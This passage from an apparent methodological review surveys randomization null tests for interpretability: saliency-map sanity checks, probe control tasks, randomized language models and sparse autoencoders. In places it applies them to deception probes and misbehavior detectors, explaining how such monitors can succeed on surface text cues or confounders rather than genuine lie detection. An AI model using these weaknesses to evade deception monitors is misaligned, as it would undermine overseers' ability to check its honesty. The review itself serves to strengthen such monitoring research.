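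Diamond and Gilpin also complained that Connor and Simberloff had counted all pairs of species together. A hawk and a finch don't compete for food, and thousands of such pairs can hide the few that do. In 1990 Lewi Stone and Alan Roberts reanalyzed the Vanuatu birds and the West Indian bats. They made random tables as Connor and Simberloff had, but changed the statistic. If two species lived on r and s islands and shared k of them, the pair scored (r − k)(s − k), and they averaged this over all pairs. This score includes pairs that mostly avoid each other, whereas a count of perfect checkerboards ignores any pair that shares even one island. With this measure, both real tables were significantly more like checkerboards than the random ones.

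Nicholas Gotelli and Declan McCabe found the same tendency in 2002 across 96 published tables. That still didn't settle the argument about competition, because two species will also live apart if they need different habitats or reached the islands from different directions.

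## Saliency maps on networks with randomized weights or labels

Deep learning researchers first used randomization tests on image classifiers. As in the ecology dispute, they soon disagreed about how much of the real system the null model should keep.

An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the highest-scoring one. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to that choice. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the label's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look grainy, so researchers developed methods that draw cleaner ones. Usually nobody knows what the correct map is, and for years people judged these methods largely by whether the pictures looked sensible.

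### The model test and the data test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that don't require a known correct map for comparison. If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

The model test replaces learned weights with random ones. The main version, cascading randomization, starts with the top layer, which produces the label scores, and works down until the whole network is random. After each step, the team made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. One of their networks, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet photographs, took 17 steps to randomize. Randomizing one layer at a time and leaving the others alone gave similar results.

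For the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorizing them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared the new network's saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. This test changes more than label permutation for a probe does, because permuting a probe's labels leaves the model unchanged. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, some researchers shuffle only some of the labels.

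Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels
- the same correlation on absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the label
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches
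- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of edges in each part of a map

To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps for 50 images with random noise, and one sample of random noise with another. Nearly all the scores were within 0.005 of zero, and the highest was 0.078.

### Which methods passed

Several methods in this table either change how the gradient passes through ReLUs (units that output zero when their input is negative) or multiply the gradient by another quantity.

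| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the label's score responds to each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Signs changed, outline remained |
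| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM passed and that the two guided methods failed. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced after they randomized every weight, so a doctor could not use such a map to find out why the network made a mistake.

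Whether a method passed depended partly on the similarity measure. GradCAM was counted as passing, although by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the guided methods did.

Integrated gradients was harder to classify. After the team randomized several blocks of the network, a bird's outline was still visible and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already raised this point in reply to a workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In this method, the sign separates evidence for a label from evidence against it, so taking absolute values discards part of the explanation.

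The data test, which used a network trained with random labels, gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially and GradCAM's became more fragmented, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also kept the digit's shape, so an analyst could easily have mistaken their maps for real explanations.

### Why edge detectors look convincing

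An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, so its output can't explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the part of the image showing the bird, so a neat outline of the bird seems like a good explanation.

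The team used a very small network to show how edges get into these maps. The network slides one 3×3 filter over a grayscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where w(k, l) is a filter weight and a is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, a has the same value at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient usually changes with it. This happens even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that the same principle applies to deep networks.

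Saliency methods that multiply by the input can produce maps that resemble the input regardless of what the network has learned. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" multiplied an image by two unrelated random vectors and found that the products still resembled each other. When the image is a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, the product is always zero outside the digit.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured this effect by removing the multiplication from integrated gradients. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences. Randomizing just the top layer was enough to change the results of both versions of integrated gradients. BERT represents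 each token with many numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, so it retains little of the input's pattern. A method that fails on images may therefore pass on text, which matters for detectors that work on language models.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images used in the original tests made some methods look worse than they were. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing of interest except the digit. A random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to the digit, so similar maps could be correct for both.

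They built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network would be unlikely to produce it. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a chosen set of five classes determined the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation passed because, like the gradient, it highlighted only the relevant object in the trained network but both objects in a random one.

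This shows that failing on one task doesn't prove a method ignores the model on every task. Guided backpropagation still fails in the X-ray example, where a user would have seen the same map from a useless network. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a test both methods can pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

### Rankings that disagree with faithfulness

Many researchers had also used the model test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change meant a better explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared such rankings with a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a map identifies the pixels that affect the network's output. They replaced the 30 patches that a map scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the label's probability fell. They averaged the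 results over 1,000 ImageNet images for each of three networks.

Guided backpropagation did much better on this measure than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although all three beat it in the model test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did much better than those three on this measure. LRP passes the label's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

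Binder and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to layers that the test leaves intact. When they randomized everything above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network, LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and marked the lake behind it as irrelevant. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank in both cases, and a method would have to be less faithful to score better on the test.

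Strong activations also tend to stay important when weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The team's theorem implies that if the strong group's total contribution is positive under random weights, the weak group's total will equal or exceed it at most about 3% of the time. Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. After the team randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 labels still correlated with its original scores.

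This objection is strong against rankings based on partly randomized networks, but it can't explain the X-ray result, because Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer there. The faithfulness measure may also be biased. Blurring damages detailed patches the most, so a method that simply marks edges could score well. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how much this matters.

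### Why random noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues found another flaw in the similarity measures. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The test treats low similarity as good, so a method that draws random dots, ignoring both the image and the network, gets a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so the test unfairly favors gradient methods.

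They still accepted that a map should change when the network does. They advised using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

The same limit applies to misbehavior detectors. Working just as well on a randomized model would count against a detector, but a change in its scores would not show that the original scores were right, since a detector of sarcasm would also depend on what the model had learned. If a probe's weights are kept fixed, its scores would change almost automatically because random layers scramble the activations it was fitted to, so researchers have to refit the probe each time they randomize the model.

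*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and LRP so that they pass the checks, by using the gradients of all the labels instead of only the chosen one. The paper claims only that this change "possibly" improves the maps.

### Later versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in several ways. They first reversed the order of randomization, starting with the layer nearest the image. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about 1 in 1,000. But the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed faster in the reversed order, and the differences between methods shrank.

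To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, their Smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. Gradient methods then did worse, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

Their Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly across the bins. The score is

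(entropy after full randomization − entropy before) / entropy before

A map of random noise already has high entropy, which can rise only a little, so the map no longer gets an excellent score. On this measure, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. In some settings, though, GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked slightly below random maps.

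The team also checked how consistent each version of the test was when they made small or disruptive changes to the images and networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often only slightly, and none scored above 0.74. All ten saliency methods changed at least somewhat under randomization, so they all passed by the yes-or-no standard.

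A test by Kindermans and colleagues, described in an online catalogue by the German research center DFKI, shifts the input and adjusts the first layer to compensate, so the network's internal computations and output stay the same. Any change in the map is then a fault, whereas the map should change when weights are randomized. The test can catch methods that are sensitive to the wrong things, which randomizing weights cannot do.

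Researchers still use model randomization in 2026, mainly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, describes both of the original tests as necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) does the same after applying the model randomization test to saliency maps for Aurora, a weather model.

Researchers have not settled on a similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism but keeps rank correlation, which has the same weakness. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomizing the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but an SSIM of only about 0.45–0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between maps from a trained and a fully randomized network, although the highest-valued tenths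 of the maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because any two smooth, all-positive maps point in roughly the same direction.

There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that faithfulness correlation, a common measure, barely distinguished between the methods.

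*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the maps of a trained weather model with those of five randomized copies, and also compares the randomized copies' maps with one another. The second comparison gives a baseline for how similar two maps can be when neither network has learned anything, which Adebayo and colleagues' calibration with pure noise did not provide. But five copies are too few for a formal test at the usual threshold, because the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

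## Probes trained on shuffled labels and on untrained language models

In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors produced by encoders. An encoder is a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Some of the encoders had been trained on text, and others still had their random starting weights. The probes did almost as well on the untrained encoders as on the trained ones. At about the same time, researchers studying saliency maps also noticed that untrained networks could give results similar to those of trained ones.

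*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) credits earlier vision research by Jarrett and colleagues with first showing that a linear combination of features from an untrained one-layer network could do about as well on image tasks as a fully trained network.

Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify a word's neighbors. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), word identities were easiest to recover from the untrained encoders. A word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech, because many English words have one usual part of speech. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data, those using trained encoders did clearly better than those using untrained ones. Grammatical patterns also apply to words missing from the training set, which a probe can't have memorized.

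### Control tasks and selectivity

To test how much of a probe's score could come from memorization, Hewitt and Liang kept the network the same and changed the labels. In the real task, the probe gives each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag.

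Label permutation gives each occurrence of "dog" its own random tag. Nothing a probe learns from those labels helps it on new sentences, so even a very powerful probe scores at chance on held-out text. In a control task, every occurrence of "dog" gets the same random tag, so a probe can memorize the tags of words in the training data and apply them to new sentences. Permutation therefore measures luck and overfitting, while a control task measures the probe's ability to memorize words.

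The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Hewitt and Liang's second real task, the probe had to point from each word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as from an adjective to its noun. In the control version, each vocabulary word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless the table gives another number.

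| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Nonlinear | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that ELMo stores grammatical information in a nonlinear form. The linear probe also memorized many of the random labels.

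Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. Here, the nonlinear probe's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with dropout. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined them. If so, a flexible deception probe might also construct a category of deception from simpler signals, and its score would be weak evidence that the model itself has such a category.

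Control tasks also helped interpret a comparison with an untrained network, which combined ELMo's learned vectors for individual words using random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, a difference too small to suggest that ELMo had learned much about parts of speech from context. The difference in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo, because the random tags were harder to memorize from ELMo's activations (65.2% accuracy) than from the untrained network's (75.7%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on ELMo must have relied on something other than word identity.

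That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Selectivity measures how well a probe can memorize words when it has no alternative, not how much it memorized while learning the real task.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any unknown word. Real language doesn't follow such a table, so a probe's score on the control task may be a bad guide to how it solves the real one.

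Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is long when a probe has to memorize thousands of arbitrary tags, even if the probe ends up accurate. They report that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

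Selectivity can also contradict the comparison with random networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets labels by prompting the language model. It reached about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes tested. Earlier experiments in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the activations, so the probe must have learned them. If that were true, a probe should learn the control task equally well from any activations. But activations that identify words clearly make random tags easy to look up, and a probe shouldn't be penalized for that.

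Despite these objections, researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut that worries them most. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a failed direct answer will become correct when researchers insert an activation from the model's written reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control gives each position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, much like shuffling labels among transcripts of the same coding task. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't explain their scores, though another property that varies within a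 position could.

### Twenty randomized copies of a model

Control tasks give a difference in accuracy but no p-value, so Méloux and colleagues use a randomization test that provides one. They first ran a small demonstration on 300 sentences from film reviews, using a copy of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than guessing.

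They then ran a formal test on three tasks. For each task, they fitted linear probes at every layer of the trained model and of 20 randomized copies. They scored the probes by tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

| Task | Trained model | Data | What they randomized | Layers that beat the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 1,000 sentences | All weights | None |
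| Parts of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Place names | All layers, but not the word vectors | Final layers |

On sentiment, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than the randomized copies, although every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. Many papers would have reported that margin as proof that BERT represents sentiment. The probes used the average of the vectors for all the words in a sentence. Even with random weights, that average carries traces of words like "excellent" or "awful", which is probably how the probes on the randomized copies succeeded.

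With 20 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.048, so a layer fails at the usual 0.05 threshold if even one copy matches it. The trained model's advantage over the copies also grew toward the later layers, where one would expect to find the meaning of a whole sentence. More copies and more sentences might have made that trend significant, so these results don't rule out that BERT represents sentiment.

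When probed for parts of speech, the trained layers did much better than always guessing the most common tag. Only the middle layers were still significantly better when the baseline was random networks, and their advantage was much smaller.

Méloux and colleagues tested each layer separately, so these p-values are somewhat too low. If BERT's 12 layers were independent and training had made no difference, the chance that at least one layer would beat all 20 copies would be 1 − (20/21)¹², or about 44%. A Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 copies. The part-of-speech result is still unlikely to be luck, because the layers that passed are the ones where earlier research also found the most grammatical information.

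Chance is an even less plausible explanation for the map coordinate result. The final layers of Pythia, a small language model, scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomized copies. Méloux and colleagues still describe the improvement made by the trained layers as slight. All 20 copies kept the learned word vectors, so their scores may have differed very little from one another, and a slight improvement could then equal many standard deviations.

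### Two nulls that disagree

As in the invented example of the coding model, probes on real medical data have beaten probes trained on shuffled labels but failed to beat probes on untrained networks. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five networks trained on large collections of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Developers hope probes on such networks will help diagnose disease.

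One of these networks, BIOT, did well at distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The data came from 65 participants, whose recordings Zare cut into 13,170 four-second segments. All of one person's segments share a diagnosis, so the shuffles moved diagnoses between people, not between segments. The table shows the AUROC for this task and for a harder one, distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia.

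| Task | Trained BIOT | Shuffled labels (mean) | p against shuffled labels | BIOT with random weights | 95% interval for trained minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.836 | 0.503 | 0.0099 | 0.835 | −0.046 to 0.060 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.0198 | 0.633 | −0.029 to 0.151 |

In the first task, none of the 100 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well as the probe trained on the real labels, so the real probe clearly found something related to the diagnosis. But a probe on a random network with the same architecture did equally well. In the second task, the trained network scored higher, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so it remains unclear whether the trained network is better. The intervals for both tasks are probably too narrow, because Zare used one random network per task and resampled only the participants.

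The two nulls also gave conflicting results in the other direction. A larger network, REVE, scored 0.767 on the second task, while three random versions of it averaged 0.574. But when Zare shuffled the diagnoses for a REVE probe on the same task, p was 0.099. These results are not strictly comparable, because the shuffling test used one averaged vector per person, on which REVE scored only 0.670, while the other comparison used separate segments.

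On a Korean data set of 1,187 recordings, training seemed to make REVE worse at telling apart normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. REVE had an AUROC of 0.570, while its random versions averaged 0.667. The random versions were ahead by 9 to 10 points in all three runs, but the runs reused the same recordings, so they aren't independent confirmations. Simple features, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.734.

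REVE's best case was detecting seizures in 23 children with epilepsy. It scored 0.793, compared with 0.691 for random versions and 0.502 for shuffled labels, but its lead of 0.054 over the strongest set of handcrafted features had an interval from −0.004 to 0.112. Zare counted a network's advantage as real only if the network passed the two nulls, beat handcrafted features with some statistical confidence, and had no access to similar data in training. No network met all these conditions on any task. Zare set the conditions after doing the analyses, so they are better read as a summary of the results than as a test planned in advance.

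Another of Zare's experiments shows that shuffled labels reveal little about confounders. Probes on all five networks identified which of two data sets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, they averaged between 0.488 and 0.506. The probes pass this test easily, but the two data sets differ in equipment, preparation, patients and diagnoses, and nobody can tell which of these differences the probes detected. A team that takes its deceptive transcripts from one source and its honest ones from another will have the same problem.

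### True and false statements in a scrambled LLaMA

Probes for true and false statements are closer to lie detection. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah, then at Google DeepMind. Shah had suggested that if a linear probe can read two features from a language model, a probe can often also read their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the features is present. Marks thought this absurd because most such combinations are useless.

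Marks fitted linear probes to layer 14 activations of the language model LLaMA-2-13B, using 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes classified whether a statement was true, whether it contained "not", whether it came from Alice, and XORs of these features. To Marks's surprise, the XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even for pointless combinations such as "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not' is present".

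Marks tested whether any large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that such combinations become readable by accident. The test involved shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and running the probes again. Shuffling erases what the model learned but preserves the overall distribution of its weights, so the null model matches the original more closely than one with fresh random weights would. The results led Marks to reject the accidental explanation.

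Commenters noticed that some probes on the reset network were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Marks traced this to the way the data were split. Each statement has a negated partner with the opposite truth value, so exactly half of the statements about India, for instance, are true. If the training set happens to include more of the true ones, the test set must include more of the false ones. A probe that learns to associate "India" with truth will then be wrong more often than right on the test set. The probes could easily learn such associations because the activations had 5,120 dimensions and the training set had only about 2,400 statements.

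50% is the wrong baseline for XORs for another reason, which one commenter pointed out. A probe can reach about 75% by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, because that gives the right answer in three of the four possible cases. Accuracy of 75%, the most another commenter got when trying to repeat the experiment on a different model, is therefore no evidence that a model represents the XOR.

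One commenter also criticized the reset itself, denying that a model with randomized weights was "a good falsification". On this view, training gives a model flexible, general-purpose representations from which a probe can read many kinds of combinations, and a random network has nothing similar. The XORs could then still be a side effect, but of training rather than chance. Another commenter sent artificial data through small random networks, and others took the result to show that XORs become readable in random networks if the input contains enough redundancy. The outcome of the test may therefore depend on which random network and inputs a researcher chooses.

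The XOR probes beat a scrambled copy of the same model, even though the features they detected have no obvious role in anything the model does. A deception probe that beats a scrambled model could likewise have found an XOR. Suppose all the training examples are about geography. "False" and "exactly one of 'false' and 'about geography' is true" are then perfect opposites, so a probe can use either feature or a mixture of both. On other topics the two features agree, so the part of the probe that relied on the XOR will push its predictions the wrong way. Marks found that truth probes often failed to transfer from plain statements to negated ones, although probes trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's.

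### When an untrained network is the wrong comparison

The common reply to all of these tests is that random networks preserve information well. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the input does. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that if the network loses none of that information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task that the input allows. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) suggests that random networks may even amplify structure in their inputs. On this view, a good score on an untrained network is unsurprising and isn't evidence against the trained one.

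An untrained network is a fair baseline when researchers claim that a model has *learned* to represent truth or sentiment. It is an easy test to pass, though how easy depends on the amount of data. Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders outperformed untrained ones more clearly when the probes had few training examples, so a comparison with thousands of labels can miss an advantage that would appear with a hundred. Safety researchers often have only a few confirmed cases of misbehavior, and they should compare trained and untrained networks at that sample size.

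Beating a random network does not establish that the model *uses* what the probe reads. Researchers often test for use by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much worse the model does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion usually fails to remove the information. After the deletion, one small network that had learned to track how deeply brackets were nested lost almost a third of its accuracy, but a newly fitted probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly because the network had stored it in more than one place.

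Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy as a result. As a null baseline, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions, which reduced accuracy by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the models needed the deleted information, and comparing probe scores could not have provided it.

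A developer who only wants a working alarm can still use a probe when a probe on an untrained network does equally well. If both reliably flag requests for help with making weapons, the words of the requests are enough to identify them, and a text classifier would probably do the same job with less compute. On the Korean EEG recordings, the random version of REVE was the better choice of the two.

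This argument is much weaker for lie detectors. The main reason to read a model's activations is to detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. An untrained network has none of the information the trained model has learned, so if a probe on it separates the lies from the honest answers in a test set, the text itself must contain cues that distinguish them. A probe on the trained model might still detect lies without such cues, but that test set can't show whether it does. A more useful test would compare wrong answers to questions the model can answer with wrong answers to questions that look equally difficult but that it can't answer.

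## Sparse autoencoders and text descriptions of activations

Researchers can test a probe by shuffling its labels, but some tools for reading activations use no labels. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features, and newer tools describe activations in sentences. The results are easy to read, which makes them convincing whether or not they are right. Researchers have created null baselines for these tools by randomizing the network under study, randomizing parts of the autoencoder, or withholding the activations from the model that describes them.

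### How autoencoder features get their scores

Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. The autoencoder's job is to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

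z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

In the standard version, f sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, which discourages using many features at once. Some newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest feature values.

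The usual measure of quality is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation. It doesn't show whether the features mean anything, so researchers also score how easy the features are to explain. Because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, they use language models to do this. A model generates a short description of a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. A model then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy or AUROC of the predictions. In a version called fuzzing, certain words in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.

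A high explanation score means only that a feature's activity is easy to describe. A feature that responds only to the word "the" could get a nearly perfect score.

### Features in randomized networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random ones:

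- the model's own starting weights, from before any training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices
- the same, but with the learned input and output vectors for individual tokens left in place

As a control to check that the scores could fall, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random input vector every time it appeared. No feature could then track a word such as "dog" across its occurrences.

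In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to 0.5. Explained variance was also much more similar between the trained and random networks than between either network and the noise control. The explanation scores separated the trained and random networks better in the smallest model. That fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

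The explanation scores also depended little on the autoencoder's quality. On a model with a billion parameters, a very small autoencoder that used only four features at a time reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its features scored about as well.

Random networks may do so well partly because they preserve sparse structure already present in the text. If an input x is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the feature directions but leaves the sparse coefficients z the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

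The features themselves looked different. In one of the random networks, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description referred to people or entities with authority. A description can therefore sound abstract even when the feature detects a string of letters.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

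H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and stayed low in random ones. But it was also high in the noise control, because a meaningless feature responds to tokens of all kinds. The trained models differed in that some of their features had both high entropy and a good explanation score, meaning they responded to many different words that still fit one description.

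The average score fails to separate trained from random networks because easy single-token features dominate it. This is the main reply to the claim that autoencoders find nothing real, since a poor average doesn't show that every feature in a trained model is meaningless. Heap and colleagues also distinguish between the average and individual features, and they call their entropy measure preliminary. For a feature that supposedly represents deception, the first thing to check is which tokens activate it. If they are all forms of the word "lie", a text search would detect the same thing.

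### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomized the autoencoder. They first tested whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them, each with the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

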